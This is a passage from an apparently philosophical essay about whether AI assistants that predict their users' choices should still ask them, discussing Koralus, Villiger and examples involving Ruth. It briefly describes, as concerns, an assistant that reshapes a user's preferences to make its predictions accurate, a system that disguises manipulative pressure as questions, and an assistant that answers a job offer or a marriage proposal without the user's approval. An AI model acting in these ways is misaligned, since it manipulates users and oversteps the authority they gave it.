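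Koralus would rather have AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the main questions on a subject but accepts that they may answer them differently. A question can change my mind by my own standards, so the conclusion is mine even if someone else thought of the question. The goal is a judgment that would survive the further questions a person ought to consider. Koralus calls this erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for asking.

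In one of the paper's examples, Koralus is in a hurry and orders dinner through an app. Koralus would normally pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would pick the same after thinking about it. But the app shows what is most popular in the area, and fear of missing out leads Koralus to order something that a little reflection would have ruled out.

A perfect predictor would order the fish, so this example alone doesn't show what is wrong with perfect prediction. Koralus's discussion of pensions comes closer. When an employer enrols everyone in a sensible plan by default, people may be better off now but less able to cope when circumstances change, because they haven't practised planning. Likewise, if the assistant correctly predicts that Ruth would decline the job and declines it for her, she gets the right outcome without working out her reasons for declining. She will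 be less prepared to judge the next offer, or to answer Tom when he asks what she would need to move.

Koralus also admits that asking has limits, since people who take on every possible question end up paralysed and a manipulative system can phrase its pressure as a question. People need only respond to good questions when they come up and arrange their lives so that easy choices are usually good ones, for example by keeping decent food in the fridge. Koralus proposes a design but doesn't test whether it leaves people better able to decide.

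An assistant might also become accurate by changing what its user wants. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses this problem, which the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has raised about recommendations. A film service can improve its predictions by learning what viewers like, or by suggesting the same kind of film until they come to like it. A perfect record therefore wouldn't prove that the assistant serves the wishes Ruth would have had without it. Asking her wouldn't reliably expose the problem, because her answers would have changed along with her tastes.

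### The case against asking

On many matters, people care about the result and not about having chosen it. When Ruth runs out of dishwasher tablets, she wants the right ones in the cupboard. If the assistant already knows which ones to buy, asking her only takes up her time.

Villiger gives a more formal version of this view for what the paper calls easy choices, in which a person could rank the options by their own values if they had time. Someone who wants to watch a film can't compare thousands of them. It is rational for them to take a good recommendation once the expected benefit of searching further no longer justifies the effort, and an accurate prediction gets them to that point sooner.

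The view has support even where the stakes are high. Most respondents in the survey that Refolo and colleagues describe would want a predictor used in decisions about their own medical care. Those in favour said it could make them more likely to get the treatment they preferred, or spare their relatives some of the burden. But they were imagining a situation in which nobody could ask them, so their answers don't show that they would give up being asked.

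People can also enjoy being understood without having to explain themselves. A friend who has your usual coffee waiting hasn't taken a decision away from you. And when an assistant does ask, the user may say yes without thinking about it, as many programmers do when they approve their agents' requests without reading them. A general instruction that Ruth has thought about may express her will better than fifty approvals like that. If she has said she would rather not choose, asking anyway may even be paternalistic.

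But the argument works only when the person has a ranking of the options or could easily form one. Villiger holds that when options are on a par, an AI can help people commit to one but can't find a better one. When an experience would change a person's values, the data for a prediction don't exist. In such cases, assuming perfect accuracy may not even make sense.

### Dishwasher tablets, a job and a marriage proposal

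Suppose again that the assistant knows for certain what Ruth would answer. The reasons that remain for asking her depend on the decision.

| Reason to ask | Dishwasher tablets | Job offer | Marriage proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get her authorisation | Once, for purchases of this kind | Yes, for this offer | Yes, but it isn't enough |
| To let her work out her reasons | No | Yes, if she is undecided | Yes, if she is unsure |
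| Because the choice matters in itself | No | Partly | Yes |

The assistant needs Ruth's permission to spend her money on household goods, however well it knows her taste. Once she has given it, she has little reason to want the final say over each box of tablets. She also doesn't need to be able to defend the purchase, and she can return the box if she has changed her mind.

The job offer is different, even if Ruth decided at the weekend to decline and the assistant knows it. Declining ends her chance of the job, and the employer is entitled to assume that the refusal comes from her. The assistant can write the letter without asking, but it should get a "yes" from Ruth before sending it. She could also give her approval in advance, for instance by telling the assistant on Monday to decline on Friday unless the employer agrees to remote working.

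If she is still undecided, an accurate prediction lacks more than her authorisation. She has to explain the decision to Tom and live with it, and the right answer won't help her do either if she doesn't know what led to it. If the two options are on a par, she also has to commit to one of them herself.

Suppose that Tom proposes to Ruth by message while she is in a meeting. Her assistant predicts with certainty that she would say yes, and replies "yes". The engagement fits her deepest commitments, so nothing is wrong by the standard of non-alienation. But Ruth hasn't accepted, and Tom hasn't received what he asked for. He wanted her to choose him, and knowing that she would doesn't give him that.

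Permission in advance doesn't solve this. If Ruth had told the assistant to accept any proposal she would accept, she would have authorised the reply, but Tom would still have good reason to be hurt when he found out. Her answer matters to both of them partly because she gives it herself, and a more accurate prediction can't replace that.
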